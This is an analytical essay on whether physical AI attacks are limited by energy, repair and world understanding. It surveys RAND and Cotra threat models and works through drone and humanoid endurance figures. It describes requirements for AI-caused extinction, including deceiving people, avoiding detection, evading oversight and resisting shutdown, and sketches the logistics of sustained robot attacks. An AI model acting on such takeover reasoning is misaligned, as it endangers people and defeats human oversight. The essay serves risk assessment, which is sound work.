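# Are Physical AI Threats Limited by Energy, Self-Maintenance and World Understanding?

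## What would a physical attack run by machines require?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that acts on the world directly, through a machine. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a laboratory to study the safety of such systems, include any intelligent device that can move at least one part of itself and works with some autonomy. This covers robots, drones, self-driving vehicles and automated production lines, but not software that gets things done by instructing people.

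Three terms come up constantly in discussions of the danger. A drone swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, so that if one is lost, the rest adjust. A hundred drones flown by a hundred pilots are not a swarm. A humanoid is a robot with two arms and usually two legs, a shape that lets it work in places designed for people. A typical humanoid has 20 to 30 or more electric motors, compared with six or seven in a factory arm, according to *Physical AI* (VerWey, 2026), a primer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A world model is software that has learned to predict how a scene will change, including in response to the machine's own actions. Given a picture of a cup at the edge of a table and a planned push of the hand, a good world model predicts that the cup will end up on the floor.

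### The case for calm

Many people accept that AI is improving fast but see little physical danger in it. They argue that machines run out of power quickly, cannot build or repair themselves, and understand their surroundings poorly.

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate the first two points at length in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Cotra works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Lee writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee takes the sceptical side. He gives rough figures for a robot prototype that cost perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repair after a few days, and compares it with a human body, which can work for ten to thirty years with the right inputs. He also cites Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, Lee visited the robots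 at George Mason University, found that they worked well, and wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but he suspects the reasons are the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair, the people needed to look after them, and thin margins.

Electronic Design's *Robots will not achieve world domination* quotes a writer who argues more broadly that machines depend on people for energy, raw materials and repair. The writer says that robots able to build, fix and supply all the world's machines would be so complex that they would need other robots to service them, which would need still more robots, and so on without end. Living things avoided this problem by starting from the cell, a fairly simple unit that copies itself. The endless chain does not seem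 inevitable, since two robots could in principle service each other, as two surgeons can, but those robots would still have to be extremely complex.

On the third limit, world understanding, VerWey quotes NVIDIA on today's language, image and video models: "None of these models can understand or interpret the 3D world." NVIDIA sells chips and software for robots, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but VerWey's own examples also support it. Humanoid robots in 2026 can finish half marathons and dance at festivals, but they struggle to find their way down a street alone and cannot handle tasks that need dexterity.

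These limits may ease at different speeds. VerWey observes that batteries, motors and sensors evolve far more slowly than software, so it matters whether hardware or software limits robots more. Cotra and Lee disagree about this. Cotra leans towards thinking that robots have adequate hardware and bad software, in which case better software could quickly make existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks the hardware is a long way off too, especially the hands.

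Lee's argument is about why robots won't soon replace human workers. A robot that breaks down after a week is of little use as a worker, but it might still be adequate for an attack that lasts twenty minutes. Anyone who uses his argument to dismiss physical attacks in general has to show that those attacks need durable machines.

### Three different cases

Some attacks do need durable machines and some don't.

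A **single strike** is an attack that ends when it has used up its machines. *Embodied AI*, a Hudson Institute report by Sobolik, gives two examples from 2025. Israel attacked Iranian air defences and missile launchers with drones it had positioned beforehand, and Ukrainian intelligence agents struck at Russia in Operation Spiderweb. People planned both operations, so neither is an example of AI attacking by itself, but they show how little the hardware has to do in a strike. Each drone has to reach its target on the energy it carries, and a pilot, a program or both must pick out the target. Nobody has to recharge the drone or replace a worn motor afterwards.

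A **sustained campaign** lasts weeks or longer. Suppose an attacker wants to keep a port closed for three months with 1,000 ground robots as fragile as the ones in Lee's sketch. If each robot works for a week between breakdowns, the fleet needs about 143 repairs a day, or nearly 13,000 over the three months. If a battery lasts two hours and the robots work around the clock, the fleet also needs 12,000 charged batteries a day. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out robots that the defenders destroy. But a campaign like this needs workshops, spare parts, electricity and people or machines to do the work, and without them the fleet will shrink within days.

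**Self-sufficient AI** is Cotra's term for AI systems and machines that could keep running and multiplying if every human died. In her example, a plague kills everyone. If the AI population is self-sufficient, the power plants stay on, robots replace worn-out parts, and mines and chip factories keep supplying new hardware. The machines need to do everything the campaign's repair crews did, as well as all the work that supported those crews.

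### Who might be behind an attack

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organisation RAND, examines how much damage different attackers could do with robots under their direction. The attackers are adversary states, organised groups, individuals and a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. The paper assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can.

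In their view, the potential harm rises with the attacker's resources. For a lone individual, the worst outcome they list is one mass-casualty event, and they leave the box for catastrophic damage empty. An organised group might cause several such events. A state might wage general warfare with people, AI and robots together, and they put a misaligned AGI in the same class as a highly capable state. These are four researchers' judgements about a technology nobody has built yet, so the exact boundaries don't deserve much weight.

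The paper also has a large gap, which it acknowledges in a footnote. It covers robots that an attacker takes over, but not robots that a hostile state builds and sends to war. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke discuss that case in a chapter on military AI and global catastrophe. Swarms of lethal autonomous weapons are one of their two main scenarios, and they also examine the barriers and disincentives to it.

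An AI that attacks on its own initiative is the most speculative of these attackers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so the conclusion rests on the limits of present abilities rather than on an absence of such behaviour.

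The limits on machines constrain an attacker only where people don't make up for them, so it matters who the attacker is. A state has mechanics, factories and a power grid, so drones that can't repair themselves would give it more work but wouldn't stop it. A small group can buy machines and use them once, but probably can't keep a large fleet running for months. An AI with no human allies would have to hire, trick or coerce people to get any job done that its machines can't do. These limits are therefore most reassuring about a rogue AI acting alone and least reassuring about a government.

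### RAND's four capabilities

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon (May 2025), is probably the most careful attempt to write down what an AI would need in order to kill everyone. Lead author Michael Vermeer summarised it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

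*RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes RAND's main conclusions about three extinction scenarios, none of which depends on an army of robots. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but they could not rule out extinction by disease. They accepted that mass-producing very powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable, though they were unsure what part AI would play.

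Across all of them, the team concluded that an AI would need four things:

1. It would need the objective of causing extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.
2. It would need control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as the means of launching missiles or making chemicals.
3. It would need to survive and operate without human maintainers.
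4. It would need to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough to succeed.

The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of the four. Vermeer still thinks it plausible that someone could create an AI with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

The third item involves energy and repair. The Sociable quotes the team as saying that once enough people have died, the infrastructure that AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down." The AI would still have work to do, because some communities would have isolated themselves and survived. The second item partly involves world understanding. An AI that acts through robots has to cope with doors, weather and rubble, while one that breaks into a control system over a network may need to understand very little about the physical surroundings.

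RAND's test was extinction, which is a far higher bar than mass harm. Vermeer says explicitly that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society did not count. He points out that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An attack that killed 0.01 percent of humanity would also kill more than 800,000 people. It would be one of the worst attacks in history but would fall far short of RAND's test.

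So the four capabilities are requirements for extinction, and an AI could be dangerous without having them all. It would have to survive without maintainers to kill the last survivors after the power stations have stopped, but an attacker who wants to destroy a refinery or terrorise a city can leave the power stations running and the maintainers at work. Vermeer and Lathrop evidently see no conflict between these requirements and the risk of attacks short of extinction. Four months after the extinction study, they were among the co-authors of *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, which warns of catastrophic attacks on the United States.

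### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

Cotra (2026) arrived at much the same requirement because she was tired of arguments about whether AGI already exists and wanted a more clear-cut milestone. *Self-sufficient AI*, her January post, describes a set of AI systems together with the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. The set is self-sufficient if, even if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely."

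The word "indefinitely" makes this very demanding. At first the machines would only have to maintain, and eventually replace, the power supply and the buildings that house the chips. More efficient software might let extra copies run on the same hardware for a while. After that, growth would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and building new data centres and power stations. Later, the machines would also have to find substitutes for whatever ran short and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra says that today's AI systems lack the abilities this would take.

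AI systems would also need to have robots already deployed, not just the ability to run them. If AIs could in principle run a power grid but people still did the physical work, a sudden end of humanity might leave the AIs without the robots they needed. Cotra considers it an advantage that her definition depends on deployment. She expects companies to automate quickly once they can, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

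She ties the milestone to extinction because AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, "or else they would be taking themselves down with us." This argument is about motive and assumes an AI that wants to go on existing. RAND's version is about means, so it applies even to an AI indifferent to its own survival, which would still have to keep working long enough to kill everyone.

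Cotra qualifies her definition with a warning that AI systems might take over the world and keep firm control of it while still relying on people for essential physical work. She therefore argues against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place.

Self-sufficiency also comes in degrees. In the debate with Lee, Cotra suggests tracking how many people the AI population still needs, and guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions. She and Lee differ by decades over when it might reach zero. In another post for her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she uses the word "adequacy" for the point when machines can first produce anything in a sector without people, however slowly. Farming has not reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters raise yields enormously but would sit idle without people. AI would become barely self-sufficient at roughly the point when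 the whole business of making and running AI reached adequacy.

The three limits therefore raise quite different questions in each case:

| Limit | Single strike | Sustained campaign | Self-sufficient AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Energy** | Can each machine reach its target on one charge or one tank of fuel? | Who or what recharges the machines every day? | Can machines run the power stations and the grid alone? |
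| **Self-assembly and self-maintenance** | Does anything need repair before the attack is over? | Can repairs and replacements keep pace with breakdowns and losses? | Can machines make all of their own parts, including the chips? |
| **World understanding** | Can the machines find the right target without a person's help? | Can they cope as the surroundings and the defences change? | Can they deal with every mine, factory and accident that people deal with now? |

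## How long can drones fly on the energy they carry?

Drones that hover on rotors usually stay up for less than an hour. *Range, Endurance, and Optimal Speed Estimates for Multicopters* (Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza, 2021) lists manufacturers' flight times for six commercial multicopters, which are drones lifted by several small rotors. The times range from 18 minutes for a 15.5 kg machine to 46 minutes for a 0.9 kg camera drone. The paper also estimates each flight time from the drone's weight, rotors and battery, and every estimate is within three minutes of the manufacturer's figure.

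Endurance, the time a machine can operate before it must recharge or refuel, can therefore be calculated fairly accurately in advance. A short calculation using textbook physics shows where the energy goes and how much of it better engineering could save.

### Why hovering is costly

A hovering drone has nothing to stand on, so it has to keep using energy to push air downwards. The upward push this produces, called thrust, equals the mass of air the drone moves each second multiplied by the speed it gives that air. But the energy needed to move a given mass of air rises with the square of the speed. For the same thrust, moving a lot of air slowly therefore takes less energy than moving a little air fast, which is why helicopters have such large rotors and why small drones use so much energy to stay up.

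For an ideal rotor with no losses, the power needed to hover is

$$P = \frac{T^{3/2}}{\sqrt{2\rho A}}$$

Here P is the power in watts and T is the thrust in newtons, which in a steady hover equals the drone's weight (its mass in kilograms times 9.81). The air density ρ is about 1.225 kg per cubic metre at sea level, and A is the total area the rotors sweep, in square metres.

The formula comes from the equations for thrust and power. Air that passes through the rotor at speed v reaches 2v further down, so the thrust is the mass flow (ρAv) times 2v, or 2ρAv². The power is the thrust times v. Solving the thrust equation for v and substituting the result into the power equation gives the formula. Doubling a drone's weight multiplies its hover power by 2.8, while doubling its rotor area reduces it by only 29 percent.

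In *A Resilient and Energy-Efficient Smart Metering Infrastructure Utilizing a Self-Organizing UAV Swarm*, Siham and Ali (2025) designed a system of drones to read household electricity meters. They chose the DJI Phantom 4 Pro V2.0, a camera drone that weighs 1.375 kg and flies for about 30 minutes on an 89.2 watt-hour battery, which means it draws about 178 watts.

The propellers are 24 cm across, according to GetFPV's shop listing, *DJI Phantom 4 Series Low-Noise Quick-Release Propellers*. Four of them sweep 0.181 square metres. The drone weighs 13.5 newtons, so the formula gives an ideal hover power of about 74 watts, well under half of what the drone uses.

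Propellers and motors account for most of the gap. Bauersfeld and Scaramuzza put typical propeller efficiency at 50 to 70 percent and motor efficiency at about 75 percent in normal use. Taking 60 percent for the propellers, the 74 watts become 165. The remaining 13 watts could go to the camera and electronics, but "about 30 minutes" is too rough a figure to support much accounting at that level. (Onboard computing is a small item in any case: the researchers' own 752 g test drone needed 130 watts to hover, and they cite a computer that uses less than 10.)

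Even with perfect propellers and motors, this drone would hover for only about 72 minutes. Hovering longer would require less weight, larger rotors or a battery that stores more energy.

A drone's power use rises faster than its weight. If the drone becomes 15 percent heavier, its power rises by a factor of 1.15 to the power 1.5, or about 23 percent, and its flight time falls from 30 minutes to about 24. Siham and Ali also arrived at 24 minutes for their drones, which would carry about 200 g of sensors and computing equipment. They read the effect of the load off a published curve and did not fly the loaded drone, so both 24-minute figures are calculated, not measured.

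*Mass Scaling Laws for Energy-Optimal Horizontal Multirotor Flight* (Patnaik, Michel and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, from outdoor flights of two drones carrying different loads. One had eight rotors and flew at 7, 8 and 9 kg, and the other had four and flew at five weights between 3.58 and 5.17 kg. If the rule is right, power divided by mass^1.5 should be the same for every load when a drone flies at the same tilt. It varied by about 4 percent at most.

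The main finding is that added weight reduces a drone's range less than its hovering time. A heavier drone has a higher best cruising speed, and at that speed the energy it uses per metre rises only in proportion to its mass. An extra 15 percent of weight therefore cuts hovering time by about 19 percent but range by only about 13 percent. The pilot or autopilot has to fly faster to get this benefit, and the test drones lacked the power to reach and exceed their best speed with the heavier loads.

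### Why a bigger battery stops helping

The obvious remedy for a short flight is a bigger battery, but the drone has to lift that too. Jain and Mueller (2019), in *Flying batteries*, worked out where the gains end. Suppose the battery weighs b and everything else weighs m. The stored energy grows in proportion to b, while the power needed to hover grows with (m + b) to the 1.5, so hovering time is proportional to

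$$\frac{b}{(m+b)^{3/2}}$$

Flight time is longest when b = 2m, meaning the battery weighs twice as much as the rest of the drone. Adding battery lengthens the flight up to that point, because the extra energy more than makes up for the extra weight, and shortens it beyond that. Better cells would lengthen every flight, but the best ratio of battery weight to drone weight would stay the same.

The Phantom's battery weighs 468 g and the rest of the drone 907 g, so it sits well below the peak. The formula gives these hovering times if its battery grows and nothing else changes:

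| Battery weight | Total weight | Flight time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.47 kg (as sold) | 1.38 kg | 30 min |
| 0.94 kg | 1.84 kg | 39 min |
| 1.40 kg | 2.31 kg | 41 min |
| 1.87 kg | 2.78 kg | 42 min |
| 3.74 kg | 4.65 kg | 39 min |

The first doubling of the battery adds nine minutes of flight, and the second adds three. Both figures are overestimates, because a drone twice as heavy needs stronger motors and a stronger frame, which add more weight. Jain and Mueller add that a battery making up two-thirds of a drone's weight is awkward to build around and may be unsafe.

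Hover tests in *COMET* (2025) show the early part of this curve. A research drone with two rotors stacked one above the other hovered for 24.3 minutes at 1.25 kg with a 66.6 watt-hour battery. With a larger battery, it was 16.8 percent heavier and hovered for 35.5 minutes, but the weight lifted per watt fell from 7.66 g to 7.15 g. These figures imply that the larger battery supplied about 80 percent more energy for 46 percent more time in the air.

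A drone also wastes energy carrying empty batteries, which weigh as much as full ones. *Staging energy sources to extend flight time of a multirotor UAV* (2020) tested a hovering quadcopter that either drew on two batteries at once or drained one, dropped it and continued on the other. Over three flights with each method, dropping the empty battery raised the average flight time from 19.2 to 22.8 minutes with no extra energy on board.

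### Wings and liquid fuel

A wing also holds an aircraft up by pushing air down. But because it moves forward, it meets a lot of new air every second and only needs to push it gently. Engineers measure how well it does this with the lift-to-drag ratio, the weight an aircraft supports divided by the air resistance it has to overcome.

Suppose the 1.375 kg drone had wings with a modest lift-to-drag ratio of 10 and cruised at 15 metres per second. Its drag would be 1.35 newtons, and overcoming that would take about 20 watts, compared with 74 for the ideal hover. With the same losses in the propeller and motor, it would draw about 45 watts from its battery and fly for about two hours instead of half an hour. But it would have to keep moving and would need more room to take off and land.

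The second improvement is to carry energy in a lighter form. Specific energy, the energy stored per kilogram, varies enormously:

| Energy store | Watt-hours per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Four common drone battery packs | 136–174 |
| The Phantom's battery pack | 191 |
| Typical electric-car cells | 250–300 |
| Amprius cell launched in 2025 | 450 |
| Amprius cell due in late 2026 | 500 |
| Petrol | about 12,000 |

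The first row comes from *A Distributed Energy Relay Framework for Sustainable Drone Missions* (Yen, Bastani and colleagues, 2026). The technology chief of Amprius, a Californian battery maker, gave IEEE Spectrum the range for electric cars. Amprius has an interest in the comparison, but the range is conventional.

Amprius (2025) announced the commercial launch of its 450 watt-hour cell in April 2025. An independent laboratory confirmed the 500 watt-hour figure for an earlier design, but *Amprius Targets Longer Drone Flights With New 500 Wh/kg Battery Cell* (McNabb, 2026) reports that the earlier designs needed special manufacturing processes and never reached commercial volumes. The company says its new 500 watt-hour cell can be made on ordinary lithium-ion production lines and expects to start selling it in the fourth quarter of 2026. Drone makers would then have to test it in their own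 aircraft.

If the Phantom carried the same weight of cells that store 450 watt-hours per kilogram, it would have about 211 watt-hours and could fly for about 70 minutes, or somewhat less once the cells had a casing and wiring. That would more than double its flight time, but it would still have to land after about an hour.

Petrol's lead over batteries is smaller than the table suggests, because engines waste most of the fuel's energy as heat. If a small engine turns a fifth of the energy into motion, a kilogram of petrol delivers about 2,400 watt-hours of useful work. A kilogram of the 450 watt-hour-per-kilogram cells, driving a motor that is 75 percent efficient, delivers about 340. Petrol still delivers about seven times as much. The aircraft also gets lighter as it burns fuel, and refuelling takes minutes. However, the engine is heavy, which is a disadvantage in the smallest drones.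 A winged aircraft of moderate size can fly for many hours on petrol.

Zephyr, a solar-powered aircraft made by the Airbus subsidiary AALTO, stayed up for more than 67 days in 2025, according to company figures reported by McNabb. It flies in the stratosphere, where it charges its batteries by day and runs on them at night. Battery-powered multicopters do run out of power within an hour, but some other drones can fly far longer.

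### Recharging and resupply

A drone's battery lasts longer if the drone lands between short flights. In Siham and Ali's plan, each drone would land at a house, collect data for half an hour, then fly to the next. They calculated that one battery could last six hours and twelve stops. By their formula, the drone would spend only about 24 minutes of that time in the air. They simulated the communications and calculated the energy use, and they describe the six hours as the result in ideal circumstances.

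Several groups have also tried to bring the energy to the drone, with very unequal success.

Docks are the furthest along, since companies already sell them. A dock is a weatherproof box where a drone can take off, land and recharge with nobody present. DJI gives its docked Matrice 4D a maximum flight time of 54 minutes, or 47 when hovering. Both figures assume still air and a battery drained from full to empty, but a careful operator would land before the battery ran out. In a wind of 12 metres per second, the drone can fly for up to 32 minutes, according to the reseller Dynatech's page *DJI Dock 3 with Matrice 4D/M4D*. The American X10D can fly for 40 minutes or hover for 35, according to its *Datasheet Dock for X10D*.

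A vehicle that recharges drones would free them from a fixed base. Dynatech notes that customers can mount the DJI dock on a vehicle, so the basic equipment is already on sale. There is less evidence that driverless versions work. The studies of ground vehicles that Yen and colleagues review mostly solve planning problems, such as where a vehicle and a drone should meet to minimize mission time. At sea, *A Classification of Heterogeneity in Uncrewed Vehicle Swarms* (Joshi, Chu and colleagues, 2026) cites several teams that used uncrewed boats as floating bases, which spared the drones the trip back to shore. Those demonstrations were about coordination and range, and did not show that a boat can keep drones charged for weeks.

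Jain and Mueller kept an 820 g quadcopter hovering for 57 minutes, compared with 12 on its own, without recharging any batteries. A 320 g quadcopter, a "flying battery", landed on top of it in mid-air and supplied it with power. When the flying battery ran low, it took off and another took its place. The main drone used its own battery only during the changeovers.

That was a real flight, but it took place in a laboratory where cameras tracked the drones' positions and a person on the ground replaced each spent battery by hand. Some landings failed to make electrical contact, so the researchers had to send the flying battery away and dock another. The experiment shows that drones can pass energy to one another in the air, but it does not show whether they could do so in outdoor gusts or without a person supplying fresh batteries.

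The relay that Yen and colleagues propose for wilderness and disaster areas exists only as analysis. Porter drones would carry spare batteries inwards in stages. At the end of each stage, a porter would leave its part-used battery on the ground for the journey home, fit the fresh one it was carrying, and take another porter's spare for the next stage. If each porter can lift only one spare, delivering a single battery takes one porter for one stage, two for two stages and four for three. The fleet doubles with every added stage, so long routes need very large fleets. The scheme also assumes that drones can change their own batteries in the field.

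### One-way flights and continuous presence

How much all this limits an attacker depends mostly on whether the drones have to come back.

A drone on a round trip can fly out less than half its range, because it needs energy to return and a battery reserve. Yen and colleagues say operators should avoid running a battery below 20 to 25 percent. With that reserve, the 0.9 kg DJI Mavic 3, which has a manufacturer's range of 30 km, could fly out only 11 or 12 km and return. A single strike is a one-way flight, so the drone needs no energy for the return and no reserve to protect the battery. The attacker may also be able to launch from nearby, as Israel did against Iran. Battery life limits the distance and load of such an attack but doesn't prevent it.

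Keeping a drone over one spot around the clock is a different problem. The number of drones needed for each position is

$$\frac{\text{flying time} + \text{charging time}}{\text{time spent at the position}}$$

DJI (2025) says its dock charges the Matrice 4D from 15 to 95 percent in 27 minutes at 25 °C. That 80 percent of the battery provides about 38 minutes of flight, based on the drone's 47-minute hovering time. If the position is five minutes' flight from the dock, the drone can spend 28 of those minutes there. Each cycle of flying and charging takes 65 minutes, about 2.3 times as long as the drone spends in position. Covering one position continuously therefore takes three drones, and covering a hundred positions that share their spares takes about 235. Wind, cold and ageing batteries would all raise the number of drones needed.

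Keeping a fleet of drones powered is difficult because they need recharging so often, even though their total energy use is modest. A hundred drones like the Phantom, all hovering at once, draw about 18 kilowatts, roughly as much as three household car chargers. But each flight provides only 28 useful minutes, so keeping a hundred positions filled takes more than 5,000 flights a day, each with a take-off, a landing and a charge. Each dock holds only one drone. The docks also need a power supply, and in a sustained campaign the other side will be looking for them.

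Aircraft that can stay up longer need far fewer flights. At a trade show, Amprius displayed a drone that relays mobile-phone signals. A company representative said in Inside Unmanned Systems' *Amprius Technologies Scales Silicon Anode Batteries for Defense Drone Market* that covering a day took eight flights of about three hours with ordinary batteries and five with the company's cells. This is a sales pitch, but even eight flights is far below the 52 a day that the docked multicopters would have to make for each position.

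## How long can a walking robot work before it must recharge?

A humanoid robot runs down fairly quickly, even though the ground supports it and it doesn't spend energy staying up as a hovering drone does. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, says its 1.3-metre G1 humanoid runs for about two hours on a charge. The American company Figure claims about five hours for its larger Figure 03.

*Humanoid Factors* (2026), a paper on designing humanoids for human surroundings, identifies motors and onboard computer chips as the main users of power and notes that balancing uses energy even when the robot is idle. Better walking can reduce only the energy used for walking, so the potential savings depend on how much of the total that is.

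### Cost of transport

Engineers compare walkers, wheels and animals by their cost of transport, the energy used divided by weight times distance:

$$\text{cost of transport} = \frac{E}{mgd} = \frac{P}{mgv}$$

E is energy in joules, m is mass in kilograms, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and d is distance in metres. The second form uses power P and speed v. The cost of transport has no units because they cancel. A machine with a cost of transport of 1 uses as much energy to travel a metre as it would need to lift itself a metre without losses.

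Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *HuMam*, trained a humanoid to walk with two kinds of neural network. Their new design cut the energy for walking forwards from 673 to 421 joules per metre. The robot weighs 608 newtons (62 kg), so its cost of transport fell from 1.11 to 0.69.

That robot exists only in a simulator, and only its leg joints move. The paper gives no formula for energy and involves no battery, so its figures presumably cover only the mechanical work done at the joints, not the heat lost in the motors or the power for a computer. Dividing power by energy per metre gives a speed of about a quarter of a metre per second, a fifth of a normal human walking pace. On curved paths, the new network used more energy than the old one, at 1,303 joules per metre compared with 1,055.

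A person walking at a comfortable speed has a cost of transport of roughly 0.3, counting all the energy the body burns, including what the heart and brain use. A fair comparison with a robot counts all the energy that leaves its battery.

### Legs against wheels

Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *X2-N*, measured the cost of transport of a real robot that can both walk and roll. X2-N weighs 30.7 kg, stands 1.3 metres tall, and turns its feet into wheels by twisting its ankles. The team ran it back and forth along eight metres of flat indoor floor, covering 160 metres for each combination of speed and mode. At a commanded speed of one metre per second, its cost of transport was 1.65 when walking and 0.32 when rolling with its knees straight.

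The fivefold difference overstates the advantage of wheels, because the robot didn't hold the commanded speed. The energy and power figures imply that it took about 47 seconds to cover 16 metres on foot and 14 seconds on wheels. The electronics draw power at any speed, so they use more energy per metre when the robot moves slowly, which makes walking look especially wasteful. Ning and colleagues acknowledge that speed was hard to control accurately because the robot could judge it only from its own motion sensor. In a fairer pair of runs from their data, the robot actually moved at 0.41 metres per second on foot and 0.45 on wheels. The cost of transport was 1.0 on foot and 0.67 on wheels, so wheels saved about a third.

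X2-N drew 74 watts while standing still, although its joints did less than one watt of mechanical work. It drew 111 watts when rolling at about a metre per second, so two-thirds of that power went to systems that would also have been running while it stood still.

Posture also affects power use. Rolling with bent knees took 12 watts more than rolling with straight ones, because a motor must draw current to hold a loaded joint still. The motor does no mechanical work, so this energy becomes heat. *Human-Level Actuation for Humanoids* (2025), which proposes tests for robot joints, warns that a joint only 40 percent efficient will drain the battery quickly and may overheat. Heat can stop a robot before its battery runs out. Overheated joints were among the causes when X2-N failed to change from wheels to feet.

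At a commanded speed of one metre per second, the robot's mechanical cost of transport on foot also rose from 0.40 in simulation to 0.90 on a real laboratory floor. HuMam's 0.69 might rise in the same way on a physical robot.

### Learning to walk on less energy

Two experiments in 2026 reduced the energy of walking on real hardware by changing only the training.

Robots usually learn to walk in simulation, where the training program awards points for good walking and deducts points for effort. The size of the deduction is hard to choose. In *ECO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a small deduction hardly reduced energy use, while a large one made the robot fall over. They instead set a limit of 60 joules for a 24-second walk, and the program automatically raised the deduction for as long as the robot exceeded the limit.

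The tests used BRUCE, a 70 cm, 4.8 kg robot, in ten runs of ten seconds at about 0.12 metres per second. Its motors used 9.1 watts under a conventional controller that plans each step from a physical model, 3.9 watts after ordinary training and 1.7 watts after training with the limit. The robot also learned to keep its knees straighter without being programmed to. Power use varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of about half the average in each case.

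*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (Choi, Kim and Kim, 2026) builds on the old observation that a simple pair of mechanical legs with no motor can walk down a gentle slope, because gravity supplies the energy. Choi, Kim and Kim tilted gravity by five degrees early in training, so that a simulated G1 on flat ground moved as if it were walking downhill, then gradually removed the tilt. In simulation, this cut the mechanical cost of transport by 6.8 percent at half a metre per second and by 15.2 percent at two metres per second. Keeping the tilt throughout training roughly doubled it at the highest speed.

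A real G1's cost of transport when walking forwards fell by 16 percent, from 0.521 to 0.436, when its training also used recordings of people walking. Without the recordings it fell by 4.5 percent, which was within the variation between trials. Walking backwards didn't improve in either case. The hardware tests covered 258 metres and used one trained controller for each condition.

Both papers count only mechanical power (torque multiplied by joint speed), which leaves out motor heat and the computer, so battery life will improve by less than their percentages. X2-N is a rough example. Even if its legs needed no power, the robot would still draw 74 watts. A battery that lasts an hour at its highest walking power, 173 watts, would then last about two hours and twenty minutes.

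These are the results on one scale. I converted BRUCE's figures from power, speed and mass.

| Walker | Cost of transport | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| HuMam's simulated humanoid | 1.11 before, 0.69 after | Presumably work at the joints |
| BRUCE | 1.56 conventional, 0.66 ordinary training, 0.30 with the limit | Work at the joints |
| G1, walking forwards | 0.44–0.58 | Work at the joints |
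| X2-N on foot | 1.0–1.7 | Everything the battery supplies |
| X2-N on wheels, knees straight | 0.32–0.67 | Everything the battery supplies |
| Person | about 0.3 | All food energy |

### Is muscle really three times as efficient?

Malhotra, Chong and colleagues (2025) report in *Humanoid Motion Scripting with Postural Synergies* that human muscles work 3.3 times more efficiently than robot actuators, the motors and gears that move the joints. They recorded 20 people performing four tasks, applied the movements to simulated human and humanoid robot bodies, and compared mechanical power per kilogram. The gap was widest for vigorous movements such as jumping and squatting, and small for clapping and raising the arms.

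I wouldn't put much weight on the number. Both the human and the robot were simulated without contact forces, which matter a great deal in a jump. The two totals also treat absorbed power differently: the human's total subtracts it from the power the muscles deliver, while the robot's total adds it. That difference alone would favour the human. In a squat, a person's muscles absorb energy on the way down and deliver it on the way up, so the human's total could come out close to zero while the robot's counts both halves.

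The human body's advantage probably comes from how it moves, not from how well muscle turns fuel into work. Muscle turns roughly a quarter of its food energy into work at best, and a good electric motor does far better with electricity. But tendons store energy as they stretch and return it a moment later. Choi and colleagues cite measurements in which the ankles supply 40 to 50 percent of the positive power at the joints in human walking. In their simulated G1, the ankles supplied 5 to 11 percent of the positive work done by the main leg joints. They suggest adding springs to future robots, which might help more than further training of the software.

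### An energy budget for one humanoid

According to Unitree's specification, the G1 has a 9,000 milliamp-hour battery, which stores 421 watt-hours at its nominal 46.8 volts. If a full charge lasts two hours, the robot draws 211 watts on average.

Humanoid robots draw a large part of their walking power even when they are still. *Identification of a Physics-Based Electrical Power Consumption Model for the Unitree G1* (2026) puts the whole robot's draw at rest at 135 watts. *Stay Seated* (2026), a study of humanoids moving about on wheeled chairs, measured a robot with the same battery capacity as the G1. It drew 111 watts standing and 101 watts sitting, in a single one-minute trial of each. Balancing uses energy, as *Humanoid Factors* says, but sitting saved only about 10 watts, so most of the standing power in these trials went to something other than balance.

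To estimate the power needed for walking, I added the work at the joints to the standing power. Choi and colleagues measured the cost of transport for walking forwards. For a G1, which weighs 327 newtons, their values come to between 143 and 190 watts at one metre per second.

| Activity | Power | Time on 421 watt-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 101 W | 4.2 hours |
| Standing | 111–135 W | 3.1–3.8 hours |
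| Mixed use, from the maker's figures | 211 W | 2 hours |
| Walking steadily at 1 m/s (calculated) | 254–325 W | 1.3–1.7 hours |

The last row is probably a little optimistic, because the sum omits the extra motor heat of walking. The same sum for X2-N is 3 to 16 percent below what its battery supplied. A G1 carrying nothing could therefore walk about five kilometres across a flat floor on one charge. The maker's figure of two hours looks plausible if the robot spends some of that time standing.

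### Moving the thinking to a data centre

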